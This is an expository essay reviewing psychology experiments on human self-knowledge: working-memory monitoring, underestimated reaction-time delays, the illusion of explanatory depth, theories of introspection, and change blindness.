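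People may be confidently wrong because they remember something real but attach it to the wrong place. In Graziano and Sigman's experiment, participants reported the item at a position marked by a cue, and their high-confidence errors mostly fell within a small area next to that position. A person who clearly remembers the neighbouring item but mistakes it for the cued one will feel that she remembers the answer. She does remember a real item, which may make the mistake harder to notice. In the same experiment, confidence fell moderately but consistently as time passed, so participants did not treat an old memory as if it were fresh.

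### Monitoring a memory as it fades

The strongest evidence that people can observe their own working memory comes from an experiment in which they compared several memories. In *Looking Inwards and Back*, Suchow, Fougnie and Alvarez showed 12 people three coloured dots for 600 milliseconds, followed by a blank of 900 milliseconds. On half the trials, participants then had to report the colour of a dot the experimenters picked, and on the other half they could choose the dot they remembered best. They didn't know in advance which kind of trial it would be, so they had good reason to try to remember all three.

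A participant might do well on the dots she chose just because she always chose red ones and finds red easy to remember. To rule this out, Suchow and colleagues brought everyone back a few days later, showed them the same displays, and had them report the dots they had chosen before. Participants remembered these dots 71% of the time, down from 92% when they had chosen them freely. Their reports of the remembered colours were also slightly less precise. Since the colours and positions were the same and overall performance hadn't changed between the sessions, participants must have based their choices on something about their memories on that particular occasion.

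As a rough calculation, suppose that each of the three dots has a 71% chance of surviving in memory, independently of the other two. All three will then be lost on about 2% of trials (0.29 × 0.29 × 0.29 ≈ 0.02). A person who could tell perfectly which dots had survived could therefore name a remembered colour on about 98% of trials, while a person who chose blindly would manage 71%. On these assumptions, people's actual figure of 92% is much closer to perfect knowledge than to none.

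Suchow and colleagues raise an objection to their own result. Participants may have picked the right dot without judging their memories at all, by reporting whichever colour came to mind first, since that colour also tends to be the best remembered. To test this, the researchers had eight people remember two patterned cubes for four seconds. Shortly after the cubes disappeared, participants picked the one they remembered worse and concentrated on it. On some trials, they could then report whichever cube they now remembered better. On more than 90% of those trials, they chose the cube they had originally called worse, and they did better than when they had to report the other cube.

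This shows that people can revise a judgement about their memory within a few seconds, but it doesn't entirely answer the objection. Participants knew which cube they had been concentrating on, so they could have inferred that they now remembered it better without checking either memory, just as a student can assume she knows the chapter she has just revised. The dots are better evidence, because the researchers looked for signs that people had favoured one dot at the expense of the others and found none.

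By the observer test, the result with the dots is fairly good evidence of privileged access, because someone who saw only the display could not have known which colour would remain in a participant's memory on that occasion. Even if participants relied on how quickly a colour came to mind, as Suchow and colleagues think possible, they were using information about their own memory that an observer did not have.

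These findings are compatible with the failures that Adam and Vogel's participants missed, because the two tasks required different judgements. Suchow's participants had to compare memories from the same moment. They could correctly pick the colour they remembered most clearly out of three without noticing that all three memories were fainter than usual. Adam and Vogel's participants had to notice when their memory was worse than usual overall. Suchow and colleagues designed their task so that a general dip in attention would affect every dot equally, which meant it couldn't reveal whether people notice such dips.

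### Setting too many reminders

Outside the laboratory, people often deal with a weak memory by writing things down. In *Influence of the physical effort of reminder-setting on strategic offloading*, Chiu and Gilbert (2023) summarise earlier work as finding that people tend to set reminders when they think they will forget, which is not always when they actually will.

Chiu and Gilbert used a computer game to study this. Participants saw six numbered circles inside a square and dragged them to the bottom edge in order. As they removed the first few, new circles with higher numbers took their place. Every new circle was coloured for its first two seconds, and the colour showed whether the participant would later have to drag it to the left, right or top edge. A participant might see circle 7 flash purple and have to remember to drag it to the right after dealing with circles 2 to 6. Each trial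 included two, four or six of these instructions to remember.

To set a reminder in this game, a participant could move circle 7 close to the right edge as soon as it flashed purple, and its position would later show where it belonged. The 52 participants in the first experiment became less accurate as the number of instructions grew, but only without reminders. When the experimenters made participants close a pop-up window five times for every reminder, participants set fewer reminders and the decline partly returned.

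Before learning about reminders, participants practised the task and predicted how accurate they would be from memory alone. Chiu and Gilbert expected these predictions to be too low, because people had underrated themselves in several earlier experiments with related tasks. Across their two experiments, they found evidence that people with less confidence in their memory were more likely to set reminders. Someone who underrates her memory may therefore set reminders she doesn't need. That usually does less harm than forgetting an appointment, so her caution may still be sensible.

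People overrate their working memory mainly on trials where it has failed and for items they remember badly, much as they are too confident that they would notice a change in what they are looking at. However, their bets on how many colours they will remember can be exactly right on average, and they tend to underestimate how well they will carry out delayed instructions.

People can overrate their memory on bad trials even if they don't overrate it on average. Suppose someone gets 4, 4, 3, 3 and 1 colours right on five trials and believes each time that she got 3. Her average estimate is correct, but she underestimated herself by one colour twice and overestimated herself by two colours once, because her belief didn't change when her memory did. Kozlova's participants behaved somewhat like this in the six-square experiment. They marked an average of 2.68 answers as high-confidence and got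 3.02 right, so they were a little too cautious overall, even though they didn't notice most of their failures. Telling such people to be less confident would make their average estimate less accurate and would not help them find the bad trials.

### The dual-task bottleneck

People can also fail to notice how long they take to do something. The clearest cases come from experiments in which people do two simple tasks almost at once. A participant might hear a high or low tone and press one of two buttons with her left hand, then see a plus or minus sign and press one of two buttons with her right. If the sign appears soon after the tone, she responds to the sign much more slowly than usual, while her response to the tone hardly changes. Psychologists call this slowing the psychological refractory period effect.

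The standard explanation divides each task into perceiving the signal, deciding on a response and carrying it out. People can perceive one signal while they are busy with another, but they can decide on only one response at a time. This bottleneck delays the second decision until the first is finished.

Suppose that each task takes 400 milliseconds on its own: 100 to perceive the signal, 200 to decide and 100 to respond. The second signal appears 50 milliseconds after the first.

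| Time in milliseconds | First task | Second task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal appears | 0 | 50 |
| Perception ends | 100 | 150 |
| Decision starts | 100 | 300 |
| Decision ends | 300 | 500 |
| Response ends | 400 | 600 |

The participant has perceived the second signal by 150 milliseconds, but is still deciding about the first until 300. The second task therefore waits 150 milliseconds. Its response ends at 600, which is 550 milliseconds after its signal appeared and not the usual 400. In general:

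Wait = (P₁ + D₁) − (G + P₂), or zero if this is negative

P₁ and P₂ are the times needed to perceive the two signals, D₁ is the time needed to decide about the first, and G is the gap between the signals. With a gap of 50 milliseconds, this gives a wait of (100 + 200) − (50 + 100) = 150 milliseconds. If the signals appear together, the wait is 200 milliseconds. With a gap of 200 milliseconds or more, there is no wait.

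The bottleneck also implies that making the second signal harder to perceive should slow the response to it less when the gap between the signals is short. Suppose that the second signal is blurred and takes 50 milliseconds longer to perceive. If it arrives long after the first, the response also takes 50 milliseconds longer. If it arrives only 50 milliseconds after the first, the response takes no longer, because the participant would have spent the extra time waiting anyway. In *Are participants' reports of their own reaction times reliable?*, Bryce and Bratzke (2017) describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which covering the second signal with dots slowed the response to it more when the gap was long than when it was short. In the same experiment, responses to the second signal took 360 milliseconds longer at short gaps than at long ones. In other experiments, this delay has been as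 long as half a second.

### The delay missing from people's estimates

Corallo, Sackur and colleagues (2008), in *Limits on introspection*, asked participants after every trial how long they had taken to respond. The estimates followed the true times closely when there was only one task, but when there were two, the delay caused by the first task was "totally absent" from the estimates. In the example above, the participant would take 550 milliseconds but report the same time as when she took 400.

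Marti and colleagues (2010) also found that people left the delay out when they estimated their response times. They proposed that people become aware of the second signal late, because a person has to attend to a signal to become aware of it and can't attend to the second until she has decided about the first. On this account, she starts timing her second response too late.

In the example, this would hide the delay completely. When the signals are close together, the participant becomes aware of the second one at 300 milliseconds and finishes responding at 600, so the response seems to take 300. When they are far apart, she becomes aware of the second signal as soon as she has perceived it, 100 milliseconds after it appears, and finishes responding 300 milliseconds later. The two responses seem equally fast to her, although she took 150 milliseconds longer to respond when the signals were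 close together.

Bryce and Bratzke suspected a simpler problem. Participants in such an experiment have to keep track of a tone, a sign and two button presses, sometimes in a different order, and turn them into two durations. They might be unable to do that even with no other task. To find out, Bryce and Bratzke replayed trials from their earlier experiment to 16 new people, who heard the tones and saw the signs at the original times and felt a vibration in the left or right hand when the original participants had pressed the buttons. Their only task was to estimate the two durations on the same kind of scale that the original participants had used.

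The new participants also misjudged the times. As the gap between the signals grew, their estimates for the second task got longer, while the true times got shorter. Bryce and Bratzke think the participants timed the wrong intervals, such as the one from the tone to the sign. If people can't report the durations accurately even when timing is their only task, their estimates are weak evidence of what they were aware of while doing two other tasks.

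In their next experiment, the researchers replaced the scale with a line that represented the whole trial. Participants placed four markers on it, one for each signal and one for each response. People watching a replay did much better with the line than with the scale. Their markers showed a delay of 260 milliseconds in the second task, compared with a true delay of 402. They also correctly showed that the gap affected the second response much more than the first.

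The people who did the tasks still showed no sign of knowing that only their second response had slowed down. Their markers made both responses look somewhat slower at short gaps, by 151 milliseconds for the first and 180 for the second, but neither difference was statistically reliable. In this version of the observer test, outsiders knew more about a person's reaction times than the person did. The outsiders had an advantage, since they could give the timing their full attention, but their success means that an awkward scale can't be the only reason why people miss the delay.

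Bryce and Bratzke also used the markers to test the idea of late awareness. If people became aware of the second signal only after deciding about the first, then only those who did the tasks, not those who watched, should have placed its marker too late when the gap was short. Both groups placed it too late. A slower first decision would also have delayed awareness for longer, so the marker's position should have moved with the position of the first response. The researchers found no such link among the people who did the tasks. With only 16 people in each group and an unplanned analysis, they may have missed a small effect, but the results do not support late awareness.

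Instead, people who did the tasks tended to space their markers fairly evenly, in the right order. Someone who remembered what happened but not when might do the same, making a reasonable guess at the times. Bryce and Bratzke suggest that participants either never formed a memory of the timing or lost it before they could report it. In their earlier experiment, participants had correctly reported that they took longer when the second signal was hard to see. Their other results suggest that people base such estimates partly on how difficult a task felt. A wait at the bottleneck may not feel difficult, so people would not have that clue to the delay.

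Bryce and Bratzke later found that people's awareness of the delay in answering the second signal depends on whether the sound or the sight comes first. This is hard to explain if deciding about one signal always keeps the next out of awareness, because people would then become aware of the second signal late in either order. Forgetting could explain it more easily, since people's memory of when a signal began may be better in one order than in the other. They could have been aware of the second signal on time but forgotten, by the time they were asked, how long they took to answer it.

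## People overrating how well they understand everyday things

Someone who thinks she understands how a zip works can check by trying to explain it, taking as long as she likes. Many people who try this decide that they know less than they thought. By contrast, a colour that someone forgets, or a response that takes a third of a second too long, is gone before she can check it.

The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one can explain how something works in more detail than one really can. Rozenblit and Keil named it in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they tested it. Participants learned to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. According to Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, the examples were three explanations of a crossbow, worth 1, 4 and 7. Participants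 then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, and wrote explanations of four of them in which each step had to cause the next. After explaining an item, they rated their understanding of it again. Later they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and gave another rating.

Ratings fell after people wrote their explanations, though the fall was modest in later experiments of this kind. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) found that first ratings averaged 3.5 to 4.1 for the items people went on to explain, then fell by 0.2 to 0.4 points. Wilson's averages imply a fall of about 0.5 points.

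Rozenblit and Keil found that people's ratings of their own knowledge fell less, or hardly at all, when they were asked about national capitals, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. They took this as evidence that the illusion is not just general overconfidence, since people who overrated everything would have overrated their knowledge of capitals too.

Children have the illusion as well. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, tested children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade, and also had adults rate the children's explanations. The adults' ratings are useful because in the basic procedure people rate their own understanding both times, and there is no outside measure, such as an actual test score, to compare with their ratings. A fall from 4 to 3.5 shows only that someone has changed her mind about how well she understands.

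### Where an explanation of a zip runs out

Most people can start to explain how a zip works. The slider goes up and pushes two rows of teeth together, and the teeth interlock. Many would stop there and feel that they had explained it fully.

But the word "interlock" doesn't explain how the teeth hold together. A closed zip can survive a hard sideways tug, yet a light pull on the slider opens it. On a common type of zip, each tooth has a small bump on one face and a hollow on the other, and the rows are staggered so that each bump sits in the hollow of a tooth from the opposite row. A tooth can get out only by tilting, and its neighbours leave it no room to tilt. Inside the slider, the rows run along curved channels, and the curve spreads the teeth in each row slightly, so a tooth has enough room to slip in or out. When the slider moves down, a wedge between the channels pushes the rows apart.

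Someone who didn't know about the bumps or the curve could use zips all her life without trouble. She would have little reason to suspect a gap in her understanding until someone asked her for the next step.

### Why devices may be harder to judge than facts

Rozenblit and Keil thought that people easily overrate their knowledge of how things work for several reasons. One is that the parts are often visible. A person looking at a zip can work out some of the mechanism on the spot, and may mistake this for knowledge she already had. Rozenblit and Keil therefore expected people to overestimate their understanding more for devices with visible parts than for electrical ones whose parts are hidden.

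A person may know what a device does and how to operate it but not how its parts produce the result. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that the question "How does this work?" can be about any of these. Someone who asks it while trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio. If participants take the first rating to be about using a zip and the second to be about its mechanism, their ratings could fall even if they judged their understanding correctly both times. The crossbow examples should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

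People also rarely practise explaining how things work. They tell each other about films and give each other recipes, and they quickly find out if they have forgotten the ending or an ingredient. Few people ever have to explain how a zip works, so they have little experience of failing at it. It is also hard to tell when an explanation is complete, because unlike a recipe, it has no last step. Someone who has explained how a zip closes can still be asked why its teeth have that shape.

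These reasons fit the contrast between devices and facts, but the contrast doesn't show which reason matters most. The boundary is also less sharp than it first appeared. Meyers and colleagues note that other researchers have found the illusion for topics without such a rich causal structure, such as how to administer a flat tax.

### Drawing a bicycle

Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, tested what people know about bicycles. She gave them a sketch of a bicycle with parts missing and asked them to draw the pedals, the chain and the rest of the frame. They then picked the correct position of each part from four pictures, in case they had only drawn it badly. She counted only mistakes that would seriously impair a bicycle, such as a frame that joined the two wheels, which would make steering impossible.

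| Group | People | At least one drawing error | At least one wrong picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about what each part does | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Non-experts with a real bicycle in view | 58 | 16% | 12% |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% |

The most common mistake involved the chain, which many people looped around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider turned the handlebars. Few of the non-experts cycled regularly, but nearly all of those who rarely or never cycled had once learned, and almost half of them owned a bicycle. The hint about function didn't help. The group that received it had a higher error rate, which Lawson attributes mostly to its larger share of women. Among the non-experts, women made about three times as many errors as men.

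The result with the real bicycle supports the idea about visible parts. Non-experts did about as well as experts when they could look at one, so they could find the information easily but had not memorized it. Someone who has always been able to look may never discover that they don't remember it.

Lawson also asked people to rate their understanding of bicycles before and after the test. Although a large share of them got the basic layout wrong, the average rating barely fell, from 4.6 to 4.5 in the first group and from 4.2 to 4.0 in the second, and neither change was statistically reliable. Nobody had told them that they were wrong, and a chain around both wheels looks complete to the person who drew it. Trying to explain something can reveal a missing step, but it is much less likely to reveal a wrong one.

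People who rated themselves higher tended to make fewer errors, so the ratings had some value. The correlation between first ratings and errors was between −0.35 and −0.43 in the three groups without a bicycle in view. But we cannot calculate how much these people overestimated themselves, because a rating of 4.6 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular number of errors. The drawings are therefore good evidence that people know little about a common device, but weaker evidence about how much they thought they knew.

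### Explaining one thing and doubting another

The usual explanation for why ratings fall is that people notice a gap in their knowledge. A woman tries to explain how a zip works, gets stuck at "interlock" and realises she doesn't know the next step. If noticing that gap is the only cause, she should lower her rating for zips but not for helicopters.

Meyers and colleagues tested this in three preregistered online experiments, with 240, 327 and 264 participants. Participants rated their understanding of six things, explained one of them and then rated all six again. The first two experiments used only devices, such as a piano key and a quartz watch. The third used two devices, two natural phenomena (snow and earthquakes) and two economic questions (trade with China and legal immigration).

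The second and third experiments also had a control group, whose members copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. Before each set of ratings, the researchers told everyone in these two experiments that understanding meant being able to describe how each step causes the next. This made people less likely to interpret the question differently the second time.

The table shows how far the average ratings fell.

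| Ratings of | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The item explained | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| The other five items | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| All six items, after copying text | no control group | 0.19 | 0.15 |

People who had tried to explain one thing lowered their ratings for the others, on average, at least as much as their rating for the thing itself. This happened in the third experiment even though the items had little in common, so trying to explain snow could lower someone's rating for zips. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining something else lowers a rating more than explaining the thing itself, because the pattern varied from item to item.

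The control group's ratings also fell, by about half as much as the explainers' in the second experiment, though its members had explained nothing. They may have thought harder the second time, or taken the repeated question as a sign that their first answer was too high. If we subtract the control group's fall, explaining an item lowered its own rating by only 0.17 points in the second experiment and 0.06 in the third, and lowered the ratings of the other items by 0.25 and 0.27. More people seem to have dropped out of the explanation groups than out of the control groups, which could have skewed these comparisons, though Meyers and colleagues point out that the effects were smaller in the experiment with more dropouts.

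Meyers and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may have a separate illusion about each topic but generalise from one failure to the rest. Or the illusion may just be general overconfidence, which a single failure can reduce. Generalising would be sensible, because a woman who rated her understanding of zips at 5 and then got stuck has learned something about how she gives ratings as well as about zips.

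Some of the results fit neither explanation very well. In the third experiment, people who explained speedometers or snow rated their understanding of that item slightly higher afterwards, but still lowered their ratings for everything else. Only about 20 people explained each item, so this may be due to chance. But Meyers and colleagues describe an unpublished manuscript in which Roeder and Nelson found that explaining how to boil an egg could lower people's ratings for other things by a similar amount. Most people know how to boil an egg, so they are unlikely to have discovered a gap in their understanding.

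A simpler possibility is that people learn how much an explanation requires by writing one, on any topic, and then judge their understanding of everything by that stricter standard. The instructions in the second and third experiments described this standard, but reading about it doesn't teach people what trying to meet it does. The control group copied a paragraph about a bedroom, which wouldn't teach them the standard either, so comparing the groups doesn't rule this out.

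### Evidence that people notice particular gaps

Wilson objected that Meyers and colleagues had put all six items on one page for the second rating, which encouraged people to compare them. In her experiment, she presented items one at a time. She analysed data from 69 students, who rated twelve household devices, then explained six of them, rating each one again straight after explaining it. At the end, they rated the other six again.

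Wilson expected ratings to fall less for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones, but they fell more, by about 0.9 points compared with 0.5, judging by her averages. The order of the task may account for the difference. Students rerated the first device they explained after writing only one explanation, but they had written six before rerating the unexplained ones. If each attempt made them a little more cautious, the later ratings would be lower whatever the device.

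Wilson also found the best evidence that people do notice particular gaps. Research assistants counted the causal links in each explanation, meaning the places where one part acts on another. The fewer links an explanation contained, the more the student lowered her rating for that device, by about 0.08 points per link. Ratings also fell more when students thought their explanation was less complete, but this evidence is weaker because they judged completeness after giving the second rating and may have wanted to be consistent.

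When people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something, the drop probably reflects both a general loss of confidence and a response to how that particular explanation went. The usual procedure is therefore a poor measure of specific gaps in understanding. A researcher who asks people to explain how a zip works and then rate only their understanding of zips will see both effects together, and may attribute the whole drop to what people discovered about zips. To separate the effects, she would also need ratings for things people didn't explain and a control group that explained nothing.

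In *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis, Wilson reports that people's ratings of how well they understood items they hadn't explained fell consistently across six preregistered experiments. Meyers and colleagues, also at Waterloo, had suspected the effect would be short-lived and might not extend to topics people met only afterwards. Wilson tested both points by bringing participants back after a week. They had kept at least some of their caution, even about devices that were new to them, and another round of explaining lowered their ratings again, by more than the first round had.

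### Political opinions

Overrating one's understanding of policies could do more harm than overrating one's understanding of a zip, if it leads people to hold extreme political views. *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013), by Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman, reported evidence that it does. When people explained in detail how a policy would work, they lowered their ratings of their own understanding and then expressed more moderate views. Listing reasons for supporting or opposing the policy had neither effect.

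The difference between explaining how a policy works and listing reasons for it mattered to the argument. Someone can give reasons for a tax without knowing what it would do, just as someone can praise a zip without knowing how its teeth hold together. If only explaining had an effect, writing about a policy could not by itself account for the change.

Later researchers confirmed that explaining a policy makes people feel they understand it less, but not that it makes their political views less extreme. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, lists two attempts to repeat the study and records both as failures. In one, Crawford and Ruscio ran three preregistered studies with 306, 405 and 343 people. Participants again reported less understanding after explaining a policy, but none of the key effects on their political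 views was statistically significant. The other, *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024), found that people took more extreme positions when they spelled out how they understood a policy, the opposite of the original effect.

One of the original researchers has since acknowledged that either set of results could be a fluke, and has suggested that the political climate may have changed since 2012. That is possible, but it would mean that the moderation depended on a particular time and place and doesn't generally result from learning how little one knows. For now, the larger and more recent studies are better evidence, and they give little reason to expect that explaining a policy will moderate anyone's views.

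Feeling ignorant may not make people more open to persuasion either. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* (2023) reports an experiment where some people explained a policy before an attempt to change their minds. The researchers expected them to be easier to persuade, but they changed their positions less than people who had explained nothing. But Meyers and colleagues had found earlier that people who tried to explain an economic issue moved further toward a consensus of professional economists than toward an identical consensus among the public. People who had not explained anything showed no such preference. Who is doing the persuading may matter, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

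The fall in ratings is well established. Crawford and Ruscio found it even though they did not find the political effect, and the experiment on persuasion began by reproducing it in a much larger sample than earlier studies had used. The drawings in Lawson's study separately show that many people know little about how an everyday device is built. It is much less certain that the fall measures how far people had overrated themselves. Some of it occurs even when people haven't tried to explain anything, and people who have just struggled to explain how a zip works may then underrate what they know about helicopters.

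## Why people misjudge their own minds

The shopper who overlooked the effect of position, the student who didn't notice that she had forgotten three colours and the woman who got stuck at "interlock" may have made the same kind of mistake, or different mistakes that look alike. Psychologists and philosophers have offered several explanations, usually with one kind of error in mind. A good explanation should also allow for people who judge themselves accurately, such as the renters who knew how much they cared about size.

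### Judging by ease and effort

The psychologist Asher Koriat argues that people can't directly inspect how strong a memory is, so they infer it from cues. Someone who recalls a name quickly takes this as a sign that the name is right. *Differential Effects of Experience and Information Cues on Metacognitive Judgments* (Ortega, Montañes and colleagues, 2021) draws on his distinction between two kinds of judgement. Information-based judgements rely on beliefs about how the mind works or about the material, while experience-based judgements rely on how a task feels to the person doing it.

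Both kinds of judgment are only as accurate as the cues they rely on. Familiar names usually come to mind quickly, so speed is often a useful sign of familiarity. But people also expect to remember words better if they are printed large or spoken loudly, and neither seems to make a difference.

People's predictions about memory can depend on whether they have done the task themselves. *Exploring the informational sources of metaperception* (Loussouarn, Gabriel and Proust, 2011) describes an experiment by Koriat and Rakefet Ackerman in which people judged how well they or others would remember word pairs. People who had not done the task assumed that more study time meant better memory, but those who had studied the pairs predicted the opposite, presumably because the pairs that took them longest had felt hardest.

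If people judge themselves by cues, changing a cue should change the judgement even when performance stays the same. Loussouarn and colleagues tested this with 40 students, who watched a picture flicker on and off. After a few seconds one thing changed. When the students found the change, they clicked on it, then marked on a time bar when they thought it had first appeared. In the first phase, changes appeared after 4 seconds, and the students overlooked them for another 9.8 seconds on average. But they thought the changes had appeared after about 10 seconds, so they believed they had overlooked them for only about 4 seconds.

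In a later phase, the researchers gave the students false feedback about when each change had appeared. They told one group it had been slower to notice than it really was, and the share of overlooked time missing from that group's estimates fell from 40% to 23%. The other group received flattering feedback and stayed at about 51%. The feedback had no reliable effect on how well either group found the changes, and the groups still differed after it stopped. The harsh feedback didn't simply improve insight, since students who received it exaggerated their slowness on 42% of trials, compared with 14% in the other group.

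The students also left out less of the time they had overlooked the change when it came late. Loussouarn and colleagues think long searches felt effortful, which made people less sure of themselves. A simple rule, such as always guessing that the change appeared three-quarters of the way through the search, would have a similar effect. Suppose Erik uses this rule. If the change appears at 4 seconds and he finds it at 12, he guesses 9 and leaves out 5 of the 8 seconds he overlooked it. If it appears at 12 and he finds it at 20, he guesses 15 and leaves out 3 of the 8. Erik seems to know himself better on the second trial, although he has sensed nothing about his own blindness. The time bar showed the length of every search, so an observer could have used the same rule.

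Koriat's account can explain both accurate judgements and errors, but this makes it hard to refute. Unless researchers name the cue in advance, they can attribute every accurate judgement to a good cue and every error to a bad one.

### Interpreting and improvising

The philosopher Peter Carruthers applies the idea of inference to thoughts as well as memories. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people understand themselves with the same ability they use to understand others. This ability has access to what they perceive, imagine, feel and silently say to themselves, but not to their judgements and decisions. A woman who hears herself think "I'll ring my sister tonight" interprets the sentence as a decision, just as she would if a friend said it aloud. She does this so quickly that she seems to know her decision directly.

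This account predicts that people will misread themselves when the available evidence is misleading. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux observed this in a patient after surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of his brain. They showed a chicken claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half, which controlled his left hand. That hand picked out a picture of a shovel. When they asked why, he said that he needed a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking half had not seen the snow, but it had seen the hand pick the shovel and could interpret that choice.

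The patient's answer shows that someone can explain an action fluently without access to its cause, but not that people with intact brains always do so. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* found that people reported the weights behind their choices more accurately than observers who had seen every choice. Carruthers can reply that a renter may have silently told herself "too small again", which no observer could hear. That reply is reasonable, so outperforming observers isn't enough to refute him. A critic would need to show that people can report a decision accurately when they have no inner speech, images or feelings from which to infer it.

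In *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, the psychologist Nick Chater denies that people have stable beliefs and desires inside them waiting to be discovered. In his view, they invent reasons when someone asks for them. His main evidence is choice blindness, in which people are handed a photograph they had rejected, as if they had chosen it, and defend it as confidently as they would their real choice. If people found their reasons by looking inward, he argues, they would respond very differently to the rejected photograph.

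The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Someone who believes she chose the face in the photo she is holding has good reason to look for its good points. People who still described their original preferences after researchers swapped their financial choice seem to have had those preferences before they spoke.

The renters are also a problem for Chater, because their reports matched a pattern in choices they had already made. In an earlier book, *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he explains such consistency by precedent. People improvise, but they draw on what they did before, so a renter might say that size matters because she remembers choosing large homes. If precedent were the whole explanation, though, the observers should have done about as well, since they could draw on the same choices. The observers may have remembered less because the choices weren't theirs, but the result is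 still harder for Chater to explain than for Carruthers, who expects people to have some evidence about themselves that others lack.

### Too busy to check

Neither account gives much weight to how busy people are when they misjudge themselves. A person holding four colours in mind needs attention to keep them there, and may need the same attention to check whether they are still there. If so, when her attention drifts, she loses both the colours and the ability to notice that they are gone.

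If this explanation is right, people should judge themselves less accurately as a task becomes more demanding, and trying to monitor themselves should make them worse at the task. The explanation fits the dual-task experiment, in which people who watched a replay judged the timing of the responses more accurately than those who had made them. It also fits the finding that people miss many of their own memory failures. But people with a larger working memory, who might be expected to have more capacity to spare, were no better at noticing their failures. And the participants who picked the dot they remembered best were still trying to remember three dots when they chose.

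Competition for attention can't explain why people overrate their understanding of zips, because they aren't doing anything else when they give their first rating and can take as long as they like. The shoppers weren't in a hurry either. Competition for attention may explain lapses during a task, but errors that people make at leisure need a different explanation.

### Misses that nobody points out

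People often overestimate how well they would notice visual changes. In some experiments, two people in a photograph exchange heads while the viewer's eyes are moving, or a stranger replaces someone in the middle of a conversation. Simons and Ambinder (2005) report in *Change blindness* that half the observers missed such changes, although most people who hear about them expect that they would notice.

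Change blindness is the failure to notice a change, and change blindness blindness is the failure to foresee that one will miss it. *Change blindness blindness* (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007) describes a study in which Levin and colleagues (2000) asked people about changes that earlier viewers had mostly missed. The new participants predicted they would be 83% accurate, but only 11% of the earlier viewers had noticed the changes. People remained overconfident even when they imagined an interval of more than an hour between the two views. In later work by the same group, fewer than 15% of participants mentioned memory when they explained their predictions, and some thought the changes would "just pop out".

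The comparison is a little unfair, because the people making predictions knew what would change and the earlier viewers had not been looking for changes. Beck and colleagues therefore tested whether people understand how much looking for a change helps. Students saw a picture of a room for two seconds, then a brief blank, then the same picture with one object replaced. Some students knew that something would change. Others searched for a pair of glasses and were asked afterwards whether they had seen a change. The students who were looking for changes did better, especially when the room was crowded, but a separate group who predicted the results expected no difference. In a second experiment, the researchers stressed the difference between the tasks, and predictions were more accurate but still wrong.

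Daniel Smilek and colleagues objected that a stable object hardly ever turns into another one, so people have no experience to guide them. *Exploiting failures in metacognition through magic*, by Ortega, Montañes and colleagues, notes that Smilek's group found people made better predictions about familiar situations such as driving. The paper also describes an error that doesn't involve objects changing. In one film, a person in a gorilla suit walks among people passing a ball. Of people who were told about the film, 88% expected to notice the gorilla, but only 42% of viewers who were counting passes had noticed it.

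Daniel Simons, who made the film with Christopher Chabris, argues in Noba's *Failures of Awareness* that people know what they noticed but rarely find out what they missed, so their experience suggests that they notice everything important. Memory failures are easier to notice. Someone who can't recall a name knows that she has failed, while a driver who overlooks a cyclist may never learn that one was there.

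If Simons is right, making people aware that they missed something should lower their expectations about what people notice. Ortega and colleagues (2021) tested this with a trick in which a magician secretly replaces all five playing cards in her hand. In the subtle version, only the suits change. In the obvious version, a mix of red and black cards becomes entirely red. One group of 60 students learned about both changes before watching and predicted how many people out of ten would notice each. Another 80 students watched one version without warning, then learned about the change and predicted how many out of ten would notice it.

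| | Subtle change | Obvious change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unwarned viewers who noticed it | 22.5% | 72.5% |
| Prediction by students who knew beforehand | 41% | 51% |
| Prediction by viewers who missed it | 31% | 25% |

Viewers who missed a change expected fewer other people to notice it, but for the obvious change their predictions were much too low. Students who knew about the changes beforehand overestimated how many people would notice the subtle one and underestimated how many would notice the obvious one, so people don't always overrate human vision. These predictions were all about other people. The experimenters also couldn't assign students to miss the change, so those who missed it may have been more pessimistic to begin with.

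Missing a change once is apparently not enough to alter someone's general belief about what people see. The students who had missed a change and those who had noticed one gave similar predictions of how many people would notice the change in the version they hadn't watched.

Simons's explanation may also account for why people who received feedback on their working memory could bet correctly on average but not from trial to trial. People can learn from feedback how well they usually do, but it comes too late to help them predict a particular failure.

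### Thoughts that nobody attends to

Adam Morris, who also led the study of renters, argues in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025) that people may be unaware of some mental processes only because they are attending to something else, just as viewers overlook the gorilla. Suppose a man judges how common murder is by how easily he can think of examples. He could perhaps learn to notice that he is doing this, but Morris doesn't expect him ever to notice how his brain retrieves the examples.

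On this view, training people to attend to their thoughts should make their self-reports more accurate. Many therapists and meditation teachers assume that it does, and their clients often say they have become more self-aware. Morris considers this weak evidence, since the clients might be mistaken about that too. He gives more weight to a few experiments. In one, people who had learned to attend to their automatic attitudes towards social groups predicted their own results on a test of those attitudes. In another, feedback on confidence ratings made people better at judging their answers in a visual task, and the improvement carried over to a memory task. But Morris accepts that the participants may only have become better at inferring things about themselves.

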